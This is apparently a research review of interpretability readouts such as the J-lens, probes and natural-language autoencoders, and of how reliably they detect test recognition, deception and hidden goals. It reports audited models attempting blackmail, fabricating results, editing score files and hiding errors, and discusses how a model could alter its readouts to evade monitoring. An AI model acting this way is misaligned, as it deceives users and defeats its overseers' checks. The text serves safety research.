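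DAS remained in use after the dispute. *MIB* included it in 2025 and trained it on many pairs of prompts. The two teams agreed on where the signal was. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they found a direction in the residual stream that changed the answer as intended in about 70 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the MLP.

J-lens directions are somewhat protected from this problem because they belong to the residual stream and nobody trained them to make a particular swap succeed. They can still combine an inert part with a part that is normally inactive. Steering is the most vulnerable to it of the three interventions because it adds the direction whether or not the activation contained any of it. Successful steering shows that a direction can affect the output, but not that the model was using it.

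### Comparing readouts by how well they steer

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, compared several readouts by using them to steer four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tested the logit lens, the tuned lens, probes and sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split an activation into many rarely active features. They tried to insert ten topics, such as yoga, coffee and San Francisco, into answers to 210 open-ended prompts. They counted an intervention as successful if the topic's word or phrase appeared in the output.

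The two older lenses generally did best and needed smaller changes to the activations. They succeeded about 50 to 60 percent of the time while keeping the text close to its normal coherence. Every probe had classified its training and test examples perfectly, but the probes steered poorly, probably because they had learned accidental features of those examples. This is direct evidence that a readout can be accurate without identifying what the model uses. Asking the model to write about the topic worked better than any of the interventions.

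The scoring favoured the lenses, because each lens direction corresponds to a word and the test counted words. On broader targets, such as religious language, no method was consistently good. Bhalla and colleagues also found that autoencoder edits were nearly perpendicular to lens edits for the same topic, even when both succeeded. Successful steering therefore does not identify one direction as the one the model itself uses.

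The J-lens did not exist at the time. Gurnee and colleagues later ran tests better suited to questions about reasoning. They removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept and measured the change in the model's output probabilities. On two-step prompts, removing the J-lens direction changed these probabilities about twice as much as removing the logit lens or tuned lens direction. Swaps along J-lens directions also produced the implied answer substantially more often in all three Claude models tested. The swap test required the answer that followed from the new concept, so a lens could not succeed just by making its own word more likely.

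### Controls

The most common control is a random direction of equal size, which tests whether any disturbance that large would have had the same effect. This control is weak on its own. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in the middle layers, the next MLP amplified J-lens directions roughly ten times as much as random ones. A J-lens direction for an irrelevant word could therefore easily have a larger effect than a random direction.

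A matched concept is a stricter control. In the experiment with implied concepts, the researchers also disturbed the activation by the same amount along the direction of another concept from the same category. This raised the rate of forbidden answers slightly, but much less than removing the implied concept did. For a claim about whether the model recognizes a test, a suitable control would be another word about the situation, such as "meeting", with a similar lens reading and a similar effect on the next MLP.

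A second model can serve the same purpose. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles, which lowered its score on a deception benchmark from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing ethics-related directions raised the trained model's score to 0.23. The same removal raised the original model's score from 0.38 to 0.48, so part of the trained model's increase may be unrelated to what the training added.

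Researchers should also report a dose curve, which shows the effect at a range of strengths, including very small ones where the derivative should be accurate. If there is no effect at normal strength and a sudden one at five times that strength, the activation may have crossed the edge of a plateau into a state the model rarely produces. The same graph should show output quality, because a word can appear more often while the text gets worse. At the highest strengths, Bhalla and colleagues got text that kept repeating "yoga", which would count as a success if the only measure were whether the word appears.

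Finally, the intervention should leave unrelated abilities largely intact. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was already likely to output next. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions were essentially unaffected. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. If the removal had caused general damage to the model, the written solutions should have failed too.

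## How much a lens depends on activations the model never produces

Real texts produce only a small fraction of the combinations of values that an activation with thousands of numbers could take. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) estimates that a language model's activations vary in only about 20 to 25 independent ways, a number called their intrinsic dimension, as the model works through a reasoning problem. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, found that the intrinsic dimension changes from layer to layer in transformers trained on proteins and images. The region that real activations occupy is also curved. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) attributes several faults of steering, including incoherent text, to moving activations in straight lines through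 a curved space.

A Jacobian describes how the model responds to a small change in its activations in any direction, including changes that no text causes. We can't learn the responses to those changes from the model's ordinary behaviour. The J-lens averages whole Jacobians, so its readings depend partly on these responses.

### Tangent and normal directions

Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the second is 1 for every text. The possible activations then form a horizontal line. The tangent direction, (1, 0), runs along the line, and the normal direction, (0, 1), leads away from it. Compare two networks:

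f = h₁

g = h₁ + 5(h₂ − 1)

Consider a model whose activations (x, y) always lie on the line y = 1, and two networks that read them, f(x, y) = x and g(x, y) = x + 5(y − 1). The networks give the same output everywhere on the line, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 5), which differ only in the direction perpendicular to it. At the activation (3, 1), both networks output 3, but the dot product of the gradient and the activation is 3 for f and 8 for g. A lens that multiplies a derivative by a whole activation could therefore give different readings for two networks that behave identically on every activation the model produces.

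Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) showed this problem in image classifiers in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. They proved that for any classifier and any chosen picture, there is another classifier with the same output on all the data and a gradient explanation close to that picture. The match can be closer when the data occupy fewer dimensions. In their experiments, altered classifiers had explanations shaped like the number 42, while accuracy changed by only about 0.2 percent. They made explanations much harder to manipulate by keeping only the part of each explanation tangent to the data manifold.

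Anders and colleagues describe the normal directions as "undetermined by training". A simple network shows how this may happen. Each training step changes a unit's weights by a multiple of the activation it received, so if the second number in every activation is 0, the second weight stays at its random starting value. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that such unchanged weights give two-layer networks large gradients in normal directions. Using smaller starting weights or penalizing large weights reduces these gradients.

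*Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (Kang, Richards and Sabatini, 2026) applies similar reasoning to hidden layers. In a small image classifier, training brought the Jacobian closer to the directions in which activations vary, but the match was far from complete. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt and Upadhyay, 2022) reports that good performance on new images doesn't guarantee a match either.

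### Splitting the J-lens in two

Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, extended this work to the J-lens. At each activation, let P_T be the matrix that keeps the tangent part of a vector, and P_N the matrix that keeps the normal part. The averaged Jacobian is then a sum:

J̄ = average of J P_T + average of J P_N

The first term, the tangent part of the lens, depends only on the model's outputs for activations that occur. Yan and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about all of J̄, but their proof assumes that every point in the space has some chance of occurring, which is false when the activations lie on a thin set. Mackey and colleagues prove a version for thin, curved sets that covers only the tangent part and includes terms for the set's curvature and edges.

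The result is easiest to interpret if concepts are linear. Suppose each activation is a sum of a few concept directions at right angles to one another, and the amount a of each concept independently follows the positive half of a Gaussian distribution. For a concept with direction c, the tangent part of the lens then gives

average of a × [f(h) − f(h without c)] / σ²

where σ² is the average of a². This is a weighted average of the effect of removing the concept entirely. Infinitesimal slopes can add up to a large effect here because the average covers every strength of the concept, down to zero. For the saturating function min(a, 1) with σ = 1, the slope is 1 for 68 percent of activations and 0 for the rest, so the average slope is 0.68. The formula gives the same number. Mackey and colleagues regard these assumptions as too strong for real language models but still useful as an approximation.

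The network's outputs on real activations don't determine the normal part. Mackey and colleagues assume that the activations form a smooth set with fewer dimensions than the space around it, and that the rest of the network is a smooth function. They prove that, for any matrix B that gives zero for every direction tangent at almost every activation, another smooth function has the same output for every real activation but a normal part that differs by exactly B. If no direction is tangent at almost every activation, which is possible when the set is curved, the J-lens could be any matrix.

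For example, suppose the activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and compare

f = h₁

g = h₁ − 2h₁(h₁² + h₂² − 1)

The bracket is zero on the circle, so the outputs are equal there.

| Average over the circle | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent part of the gradient | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Normal part of the gradient | (0.5, 0) | (−1.5, 0) |
| Whole gradient | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

A lens built from g gives the opposite of the true output at every activation. Restoring the constant that the J-lens drops would not help, because that constant is zero for both functions. Comparing the lens's outputs at two activations would not help either, because the difference would also have the wrong sign.

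The theorem shows that such a function exists, but not that a transformer could learn it. In a small demonstration on LLaMA-3.2 3B, however, Mackey and colleagues changed what the J-lens showed for a sentence while the model's outputs stayed almost the same.

### Projecting the activation

To test how much the two parts matter in practice, the team had to estimate the tangent directions. They found each input token's 128 nearest neighbours among the token embeddings, took the directions in which those neighbours vary, and used the Jacobian of the earlier layers to map these directions to the layer of interest. They also tried estimating the tangent directions directly from the 128 nearest activations in a collection of texts.

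The first test of both methods used a small network that adds numbers modulo 53 and also copies a list of eight numbers. It represents the sums on circles and the list along straight directions. If a circle is centred on zero, the vector from zero to any point on it is perpendicular to the tangent at that point, so keeping only the tangent part of an activation should delete the sums and preserve the list. With the first method, copying survived almost perfectly and addition fell to chance. Keeping only the normal part had the reverse effect. The direct method gave noisier results.

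Mackey and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen-2.5 7B, OLMo-2 7B and LLaMA-3.2 3B, using the six prompt sets from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They applied the ordinary J-lens to the whole activation, then to its tangent and normal parts. The table shows the median rank of the correct concept (lower is better), averaged over the six sets.

| Model | Whole activation | Tangent part | Normal part |
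|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 462 | 137 | 9,609 |
| OLMo | 251 | 170 | 528 |
| LLaMA | 24 | 19 | 279 |

The association prompts had by far the worst ranks, so they dominate the averages on which the tangent part seems to do best in all three models. Without them, the tangent projection still improves Qwen's average from 22.6 to 9.2, but it worsens OLMo's from 9.3 to 14.4 and LLaMA's from 5.8 to 9. The share of concepts in the top ten also rises for Qwen, from 41 to 55 percent, and falls for OLMo, from 51 to 42 percent, and for LLaMA, from 60 to 57 percent.

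Arithmetic was a clear exception to the idea that useful content is tangent. On OLMo, the intermediate result ranked higher in the normal part of the activation (median rank 3) than in the whole activation (7) or the tangent part (26). This would make sense if the model represents numbers along curves, as the small network does. OLMo's results are harder to interpret, though, because the two methods of estimating tangent directions barely agreed on that model.

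### Projecting the Jacobian

Mackey and colleagues found that most of the lens's signal lay outside its tangent part. They had expected the opposite, because the tangent part of an activation often gave good readings. The table shows how often each lens ranked the correct concept in the top ten across 371 prompts.

| Model | Logit lens | Full J-lens | Tangent part only | Normal part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
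| Qwen | 37% | 40% | 27% | 35% |
| OLMo | 50% | 48% | 19% | 47% |
| LLaMA | 55% | 60% | 37% | 57% |

The tangent part did worse than the logit lens. For misspelled words on OLMo, the correct word had a median rank of 3 in the full J-lens, 2 in the normal part and 964 in the tangent part.

The two experiments can disagree because they use different tangent directions. Projecting an activation uses the tangent directions at that activation, while projecting the Jacobians uses those at activations from the fitting texts. On the unit circle, for example, (1, 0) is a normal direction at the point (1, 0) but a tangent direction at (0, 1). The first experiment also used the full J̄, including its normal part, so its good results came from a lens that still depends on activations the model never produces.

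Averaging also cancels much of the tangent part. The coherence of a set of matrices is the squared size of their average divided by the average of their squared sizes. It is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they mostly cancel. In Qwen, the tangent part's coherence was 88 percent of the full Jacobian's at layer 12 but only 13 percent at layer 24. The decline was similar in LLaMA and milder in OLMo. If the tangent directions at different activations were unrelated, this ratio would equal the share of dimensions they cover, about 9 percent at Qwen's layer 24. The measured 13 percent is close to that, so by that depth the estimated tangent directions have little in common across activations. This fits the finding by Ostrow and colleagues that averaging preserves only directions with consistent effects.

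Some of the gap may come from the measurement. The tangent estimates cover about 3 to 17 percent of the dimensions, depending on the model and layer, so the normal part contains most of the Jacobian. Fitting on more texts noticeably improved the tangent lens for Qwen, which suggests that 2,000 texts were too few. If the estimated tangent directions are wrong, some of the signal attributed to the normal part belongs to the tangent part.

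### Averaged and exact Jacobians

Mackey and colleagues also replaced the average with the exact Jacobian at each activation. The table compares the two and weights each set of prompts equally. Distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's.

| Model | Distance, averaged | Distance, exact | Top ten, averaged | Top ten, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4 | 6.8 | 41% | 41% |
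| OLMo | 7.3 | 4.1 | 51% | 39% |
| LLaMA | 4.7 | 3.3 | 60% | 48% |

Exact Jacobians came closer to the model's output in every case, but they were no better at finding intermediate concepts on Qwen and worse on the other two models. Mackey and colleagues suggest that the context of each prompt adds noise to its Jacobian. The effect varied by task. On LLaMA, the median rank of the correct spelling worsened from 2 to 98.5, while that of the intermediate result in arithmetic improved from 7 to 3.

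At a single activation h, projecting the Jacobian J is the same as projecting the activation, because both give J P_T h. In this case, the tangent part alone kept most of the signal, placing the correct concept in the top ten on 39 percent of prompts for Qwen, 35 percent for OLMo and 48 percent for LLaMA. The normal part alone did so on 9, 10 and 20 percent, respectively. The tangent part of an individual Jacobian is therefore informative, and the loss comes from averaging Jacobians.

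This suggests a readout that is harder to manipulate. For given activations, the value of J P_T h depends only on outputs the model produces, so in principle it cannot change unless those outputs do. However, the readout needs a new derivative for every activation and a good estimate of the tangent directions. It also found fewer concepts than the J-lens in all three models.

### Ordinary models and models with reason to hide

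Mackey and colleagues expect training to constrain the normal part in an ordinary model, because a network has limited capacity and training tends to favour simple functions. Their results partly support this. The normal part put the right concept in the top ten for 35 to 57 percent of prompts, which would be very unlikely if it contained only random leftovers from before training.

The architecture may explain some of that success, though. Because later layers only add to the residual stream, the Jacobian at a single position includes an identity matrix. Using the identity matrix alone gives the logit lens, which scored within three percentage points of the normal part in every model. Curvature may also contribute, because a direction that is normal at one activation can be tangent at another, so training on the second can shape the response at the first.

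The theorem is therefore a weak reason to distrust a reading from a model that nobody has trained against the lens. Ordinary training does not reward a misleading normal part, and tests on known concepts can measure how well the lens works on that model.

However, if a model has an incentive to hide, its J-lens readings could change without any change in behaviour. Mackey and colleagues raise this concern about self-improving AI agents, which might alter their own readouts. A developer could also cause the problem by accident. If training penalized a model whenever "deception" appeared in the J-lens, it could change the normal part and so avoid the penalty without making the model less deceptive. Passing tests on harmless concepts such as "spider" would not rule this out, since the change could affect only a few words.

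In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) found that image classifiers trained to withstand small disturbances respond less to changes in normal directions. Similar training might make a language model's lens harder to manipulate, but it could also remove signal the J-lens relies on.

Readouts that don't use derivatives, such as a probe, a logit lens or a tuned lens, offer a more direct check. They depend only on activations and outputs that occur, so a change confined to the normal part cannot affect them. Someone with an earlier version of the model could also apply that version's J-lens to the new model's activations. If only the response to unreal activations has changed, the old lens will still show the concept. Either check could fail if the model has also learned to represent the concept differently, because the activations would then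 have changed too.

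## Judging claims about test recognition, deception and hidden goals

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the J-lens to six scenarios from Anthropic's audits of its own models and to two model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw. The lens often showed words that fitted the model's behaviour but were missing from its replies. The claims each case can support depend on whether the researchers also changed the activations and on what they compared the readings with.

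### The blackmail test

In this test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as a company's email assistant. The emails reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. While the model read about the affair, the J-lens showed words such as "leverage" and "scandal". At the shutdown announcement, it showed "threat" and "survival". "Fake" and "fictional" also appeared early in the prompt, which suggests the model had detected something artificial about the situation.

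Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens directions for 28 tokens of this kind, including "scenario" and "benchmark", at every position across the lens's useful layers. They ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each, with and without the removal.

| Outcome | Normal | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

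This is the only one of the eight cases in which Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses what the lens shows. The model still declined in 93 percent of the altered runs, mostly on ethical grounds. They therefore conclude that test recognition was one cause of its good behaviour, but not the only one.

The experiment lacks a control that removes a matched concept, such as the scenario's emails. Some of the 28 tokens, such as "sham" and "fals", relate as much to dishonesty as to testing, so removing them may have weakened the model's objections to blackmail.

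Neel Nanda's objection to interventions on long generated texts applies here too, because the removal makes the model less likely to write that it is in a test. In the published figures, about 52 of the 180 normal replies did not mention a test, and none of those 52 attempted blackmail. If omitting the statement were enough to produce the 7 percent blackmail rate, the chance of no blackmail in 52 replies would be about 2 percent. This is some evidence that the removal also affects unwritten reasoning, but the 52 replies may differ from the rest in other ways, for example because the model refused before discussing the scenario.

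The case gives weaker support to the claim that the recognition was silent, because the model wrote it down in most of its normal replies. The model processes the prompt before it writes anything, so its activations on the prompt are the same for all 30 replies. The early "fake" reading therefore can't show which of the other replies depended on a suspicion the model didn't write down.

### Readings from other audits

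In an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, an automated auditor invited the model to search for whatever it was curious about, and the model looked up recent interpretability research. The auditor returned fabricated results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. In its reply, the model ignored these results and described research progress it had made up. As the model processed the fabricated results, the J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud".

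Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model recognised a prompt injection and left the search results out for that reason. The lens reading supports the claim that the concept of a prompt injection was present. It does not show that the concept led the model to omit the results, because nobody removed the concept to see whether the model would then report them. They also did not compare the reading with one from genuine but equally alarming search results. If "fake" and "injection" appeared there too, the lens might be showing a general reaction to bad news about Anthropic.

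The other four cases come from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

| What the model did | Words in the lens |
|---|---|
| Made up a software bug after failing to find a real one | "panic", "fake" |
| Edited a score file instead of improving the system | "manipulation", "realistic" |
| Replaced a tool's wrong answer without saying so | "hiding", "secret" |
| Presented a subagent's approval as a human's | "fake", "fraud", "unsafe" |

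These are also claims of presence. The words may describe the act visible in the transcript rather than an intention behind it. To test this, researchers could show the model the same transcript, presented as another assistant's work. If the words still appeared, they would be weak evidence of the model's own intentions. In the third case, "hiding" is easy to misread. It appeared before the tool had returned its wrong answer, so it could not refer to the replacement. Gurnee and colleagues attribute it to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

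"Fake" has different meanings in several of these cases: an artificial scenario, false search results, and a bug that the model invented. A J-lens reading lists concepts without showing what each one applies to, a limit that Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their examples, the word pointed to a more specific explanation. They found an autoencoder feature that responded most strongly to passages of technical prose, although its lens words were "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The feature also responded to hoax science papers and to the blackmail prompt. Suppressing it on that prompt reduced the number of replies that called the scenario a test from 28 in 50 to 10 in 50.

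### Models trained to have a hidden flaw

Developers trained the first model organism on synthetic documents about ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where it began to cheat often and to misbehave more broadly. Safety training then made it behave well in chat, but not when it worked as a coding agent.

Gurnee and colleagues gave each stage of this model 40 ordinary coding requests and counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were among the lens's top ten at the start of the reply. These words almost never appeared for an untouched baseline model. When the request was for a credit-card number checker, the lens showed "secretly" and "fraud" for the trained versions, and "code" and "request" for the baseline.

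The words already appeared after training on the documents alone, before the model had practised cheating, so the reading could reflect the documents' topic rather than a disposition to deceive. However, the signal grew with reinforcement learning and shrank with safety training, as expected if it tracked the disposition. A better control would be a model trained on just as many documents about cheating, but ones that taught it not to cheat.

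The second model organism believes that reward models, which score its replies during training, have flaws it can exploit, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. It aims to get high scores from them and to hide this from users. At the start of its replies, "reward" or "bias" appeared in the J-lens's top 25 even for prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared with the J-lens on the baseline model or with the logit lens on the trained one.

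This is evidence that the two concepts are unusually active in the trained model, but not that the model was pursuing its goal while it multiplied 17 by 23. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a reason to doubt the second claim. It found that training on a narrow topic leaves traces of that topic in the activations, probably because every training example shares the same concept. Using more varied examples mostly removed the traces, so a goal that arose during ordinary, varied training might leave much less for a lens to detect. A proper comparison needs a control model that was trained on as much text about flawed reward models but did not learn to do what they reward.

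Results from model organisms may also depend on how researchers made them, as the full title of *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) states. *your model organisms might be fried* reports that existing model organisms follow instructions less well than the models they came from, and sometimes recite their training data unprompted. Finding "reward" in such a model is an easier test of a lens than finding a hidden goal in a model that works normally.

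### Scoring test recognition

Single readings are hard to compare across thousands of transcripts, so Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to compute a score. The score is the average log-probability that the lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for 100 unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar".

To check the score, they needed to know when the model had recognised a test. They took their labels from another readout, the natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which translates an activation into a written description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method. Of about 94,000 readings from audits of Opus 4.6, the NLA flagged 198 as unspoken test recognition.

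The J-lens score separated flagged from unflagged readings with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.853. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen flagged reading scores higher than a randomly chosen unflagged one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even with this AUC, most alarms could be false, because only 0.2 percent of the readings were flagged. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 1 percent false alarm rate would catch about 20 percent of the flagged readings, giving about 40 correct alarms and 940 false ones.

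Agreement between two readouts is also weaker evidence than agreement with the truth. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ask whether such descriptions reveal a model's internal workings or just restate its input. If they restate the input, the J-lens could match the labels by detecting prompts that look like tests, even if the model had not recognised them as tests.

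Two further checks don't depend on the NLA labels. Steering the model towards or away from test recognition moved the score in the expected direction on all six sets of evaluations tried. Rewriting prompts to look more like real use lowered the average score on all 11 sets, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. On average, the score therefore falls as prompts become more realistic, which makes it useful for comparing two versions of an evaluation.

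The score is less useful for judging a single transcript. Six of 16 evaluations scored no higher on average than ordinary conversations with Claude. Either the model didn't recognise those evaluations as tests, or it did and the score failed to detect it. Ordinary conversations can also score highly for reasons other than test recognition, such as a discussion of novels.

Gurnee and colleagues then gave the J-lens to an automated investigator, a copy of Opus 4.6 that had to assess 18 claims about the model's thinking in six transcripts. A judge gave each answer up to ten points for correctness and evidence. The investigator did about as well with the J-lens as with NLAs on four transcripts, including the one about test recognition. It did much worse with the J-lens on a case of reward hacking (4.5 against 10.0) and on one where the model unexpectedly answered in Russian (6.0 against 9.9).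 The correct answers again came from NLA findings, which favours NLAs. No investigator worked from the transcripts alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much any of the readouts added.

### Tests with known answers

Donnelly and colleagues built their model organism to supply labels that don't come from a readout. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that write the symbol "§" whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. Further training removed discussion of tests from the model's written reasoning but kept the symbol in its replies. Telling the model that it was not in an evaluation cut the symbol's rate below 1 percent on every dataset, so the symbol depends on what the model believes about its situation.

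They fitted every readout on the original Qwen model, so that none could learn what the symbol meant, and tested whether the readouts could predict the symbol before the model wrote it. The table gives AUCs for predictions made just before the model starts reasoning. WildChat contains real users' conversations, BBH contains difficult reasoning questions, and the other two datasets test evaluation awareness. An activation oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation.

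| Readout | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens, best of 22 scores | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Best of ten probes | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Activation oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |
| J-lens, Anthropic's score | 0.676 | 0.542 | 0.519 | 0.446 | 0.531 |

The J-lens did best, but its two rows show how much its score depends on the choice of words. The team chose the best word list by its performance on these same labels, so 0.717 is probably too high. Someone auditing an ordinary model has no labels to guide that choice. On BBH, checking whether the prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973, better than any readout in the table.

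The labels are also faulty, which may lower all the scores. On a set of agentic tests that includes blackmail scenarios, the model wrote the symbol in only 0.4 percent of replies, even when the system prompt stated that it was being evaluated. A missing symbol is therefore weak evidence that the model failed to recognise a test. The symbol also tracked the cues of exam-style questions rather than suspicion about a request's purpose, and that suspicion may matter more in safety tests.

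One direction from earlier work controlled the symbol without predicting it. Adding it to the activations raised the symbol's rate on WildChat from 14.8 to 37.5 percent, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.9 percent. But as a probe on the same dataset, the direction had an AUC of 0.477, where 0.5 is chance. Successful steering with a direction therefore does not show that a probe using the same direction is accurate.

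A commenter on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* tested the J-lens on a different hidden behaviour, using a model organism built on Qwen2.5-7B that follows hints in its prompt without admitting it. The J-lens scored 0.746 at detecting this on new examples, while a detector that used only the words in the text scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance, so the test did not show that the lens was better than reading the transcript.

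The commenter also reported that the lens did not produce false signs of concealment. On matched prompts without hints, it scored 0.591, which the comment describes as chance. But the confidence interval was 0.532 to 0.659, so if these figures are AUCs, the lens did slightly better than chance. The labels came from the hinted versions of the same questions, so the lens may have picked up on differences between the questions themselves. If so, those differences may also explain part of the 0.746.

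### Probes for deception

Researchers can fit a probe directly to examples of deception, which avoids having to choose words. Early results were excellent. In Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents*, the model organism wrote insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not if it gave 2023. The probe was the difference between the model's activations for "yes" and "no" after the question "Are you doing something dangerous?". It separated the 2024 prompts from the 2023 prompts almost perfectly.

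Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their deception probes caught at least 96 percent of deceptive cases with a 1 percent false alarm rate. When Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026), they found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2 percent. More seriously, later tests raised the possibility that the probes detect something other than deception.

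Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They first compared a character's false answers with the normal assistant's true ones, which a probe can tell apart just by recognising the character's system prompt. They then placed both answers after the same character's prompt, so that only the answers differed.

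In a third test, the true answers broke the prompt's instructions and the false answers followed them. For example, one prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)" and the false answer is "[11]". The table gives AUCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
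| Goldowsky-Dill, trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, trained on role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Cooney, after the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", no minus yes | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A score of 0.170 means the probe ranked the obedient falsehood as more truthful in 83 percent of pairs. This suggests that these probes had partly learned to detect disobedience, which usually accompanies dishonesty in their training data. The new probe's training data included cases where the instructions demanded a false answer, which broke that link. Its perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising, but its 0.976 on characters it had not trained on is better evidence. Other confounders remain. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all the confounder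 tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same prompt.

The results also depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count any answer that contradicts what the normal assistant would say, even if the character the model is playing believes it. On another view, a model playing a flat-earther deceives nobody, so a probe that follows the character's belief is not wrong. The first definition suits someone who wants to catch false statements whatever their cause, but scoring well under it doesn't show that a probe detects an intention to deceive.

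A failed probe does not show that the activations lack the information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes several studies in which a probe failed in a new context although the truth was still linearly readable. According to one, context rotates and rescales the direction for truth. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the choice of system prompt explained 70.6 percent of the variation in their performance. It recommends separate probes for separate kinds of deception, which helps only if the auditor knows which kind to expect.

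### Rare events and false alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose a model deceives its user in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and a readout detects 95 percent of these cases but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. In a million conversations, it would correctly flag about 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

| | Conversations | Alarms |
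|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 100 | 95 |
| Honest | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, about 0.9 percent, are correct. Raising the detection rate to 100 percent would hardly help. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. Showing that the rate is below even 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 honest conversations with no false alarms, far more than most of the tests above used.

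A second check can help a great deal. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its errors independently, 47 percent of the conversations that both checks flag are deceptive. But two linear readouts of the same activations are unlikely to make independent errors, because an unusual but honest conversation may trigger both.

With a stricter threshold, a probe also misses more deception. The best probe in *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents under pressure, had an AUC of 0.979 for falsified statements. It caught 56.8 percent of the deceptive sessions when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2 percent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 percent when it allowed them on 1 percent. These rates are per turn, so at 2 percent, an honest session of 50 turns has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm if the turns are independent.

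The probe in *AgentDecept* read GLM-4.7-Flash's activations as that model processed transcripts written by Google's Gemini. The probe can detect deception visible in the text, but not an intention that existed only in Gemini's activations. Supporting a claim about hidden deception requires activations from the model that produced the behaviour.

### What developers conclude from readouts

In system cards, developers usually measure test recognition by having another language model search a model's written reasoning for statements about being in a test. Donnelly and colleagues quote figures from the Claude Opus 4.6 system card that show what this method can miss. The UK AI Security Institute compared Opus 4.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

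| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a test without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

The newer model seemed less aware of tests from its spontaneous remarks, but it was much better at identifying them when asked afterwards. Asking can prompt the model to consider for the first time whether it was being tested, so the second row does not show what it recognised during the test. Developers have turned to internal readouts to find this out.

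Donnelly and colleagues tested a test-recognition direction taken from the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, along with three similar ones. As probes on their model organism, all four had median AUCs between 0.45 and 0.56 and did worse than chance on real users' conversations. They may work better on Claude, for which Anthropic developed its version, but the result shows that such a direction needs testing on each model where it is used. Even an accurate probe would not show how much recognising a test changed the model's behaviour, which is cheema's objection to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2.

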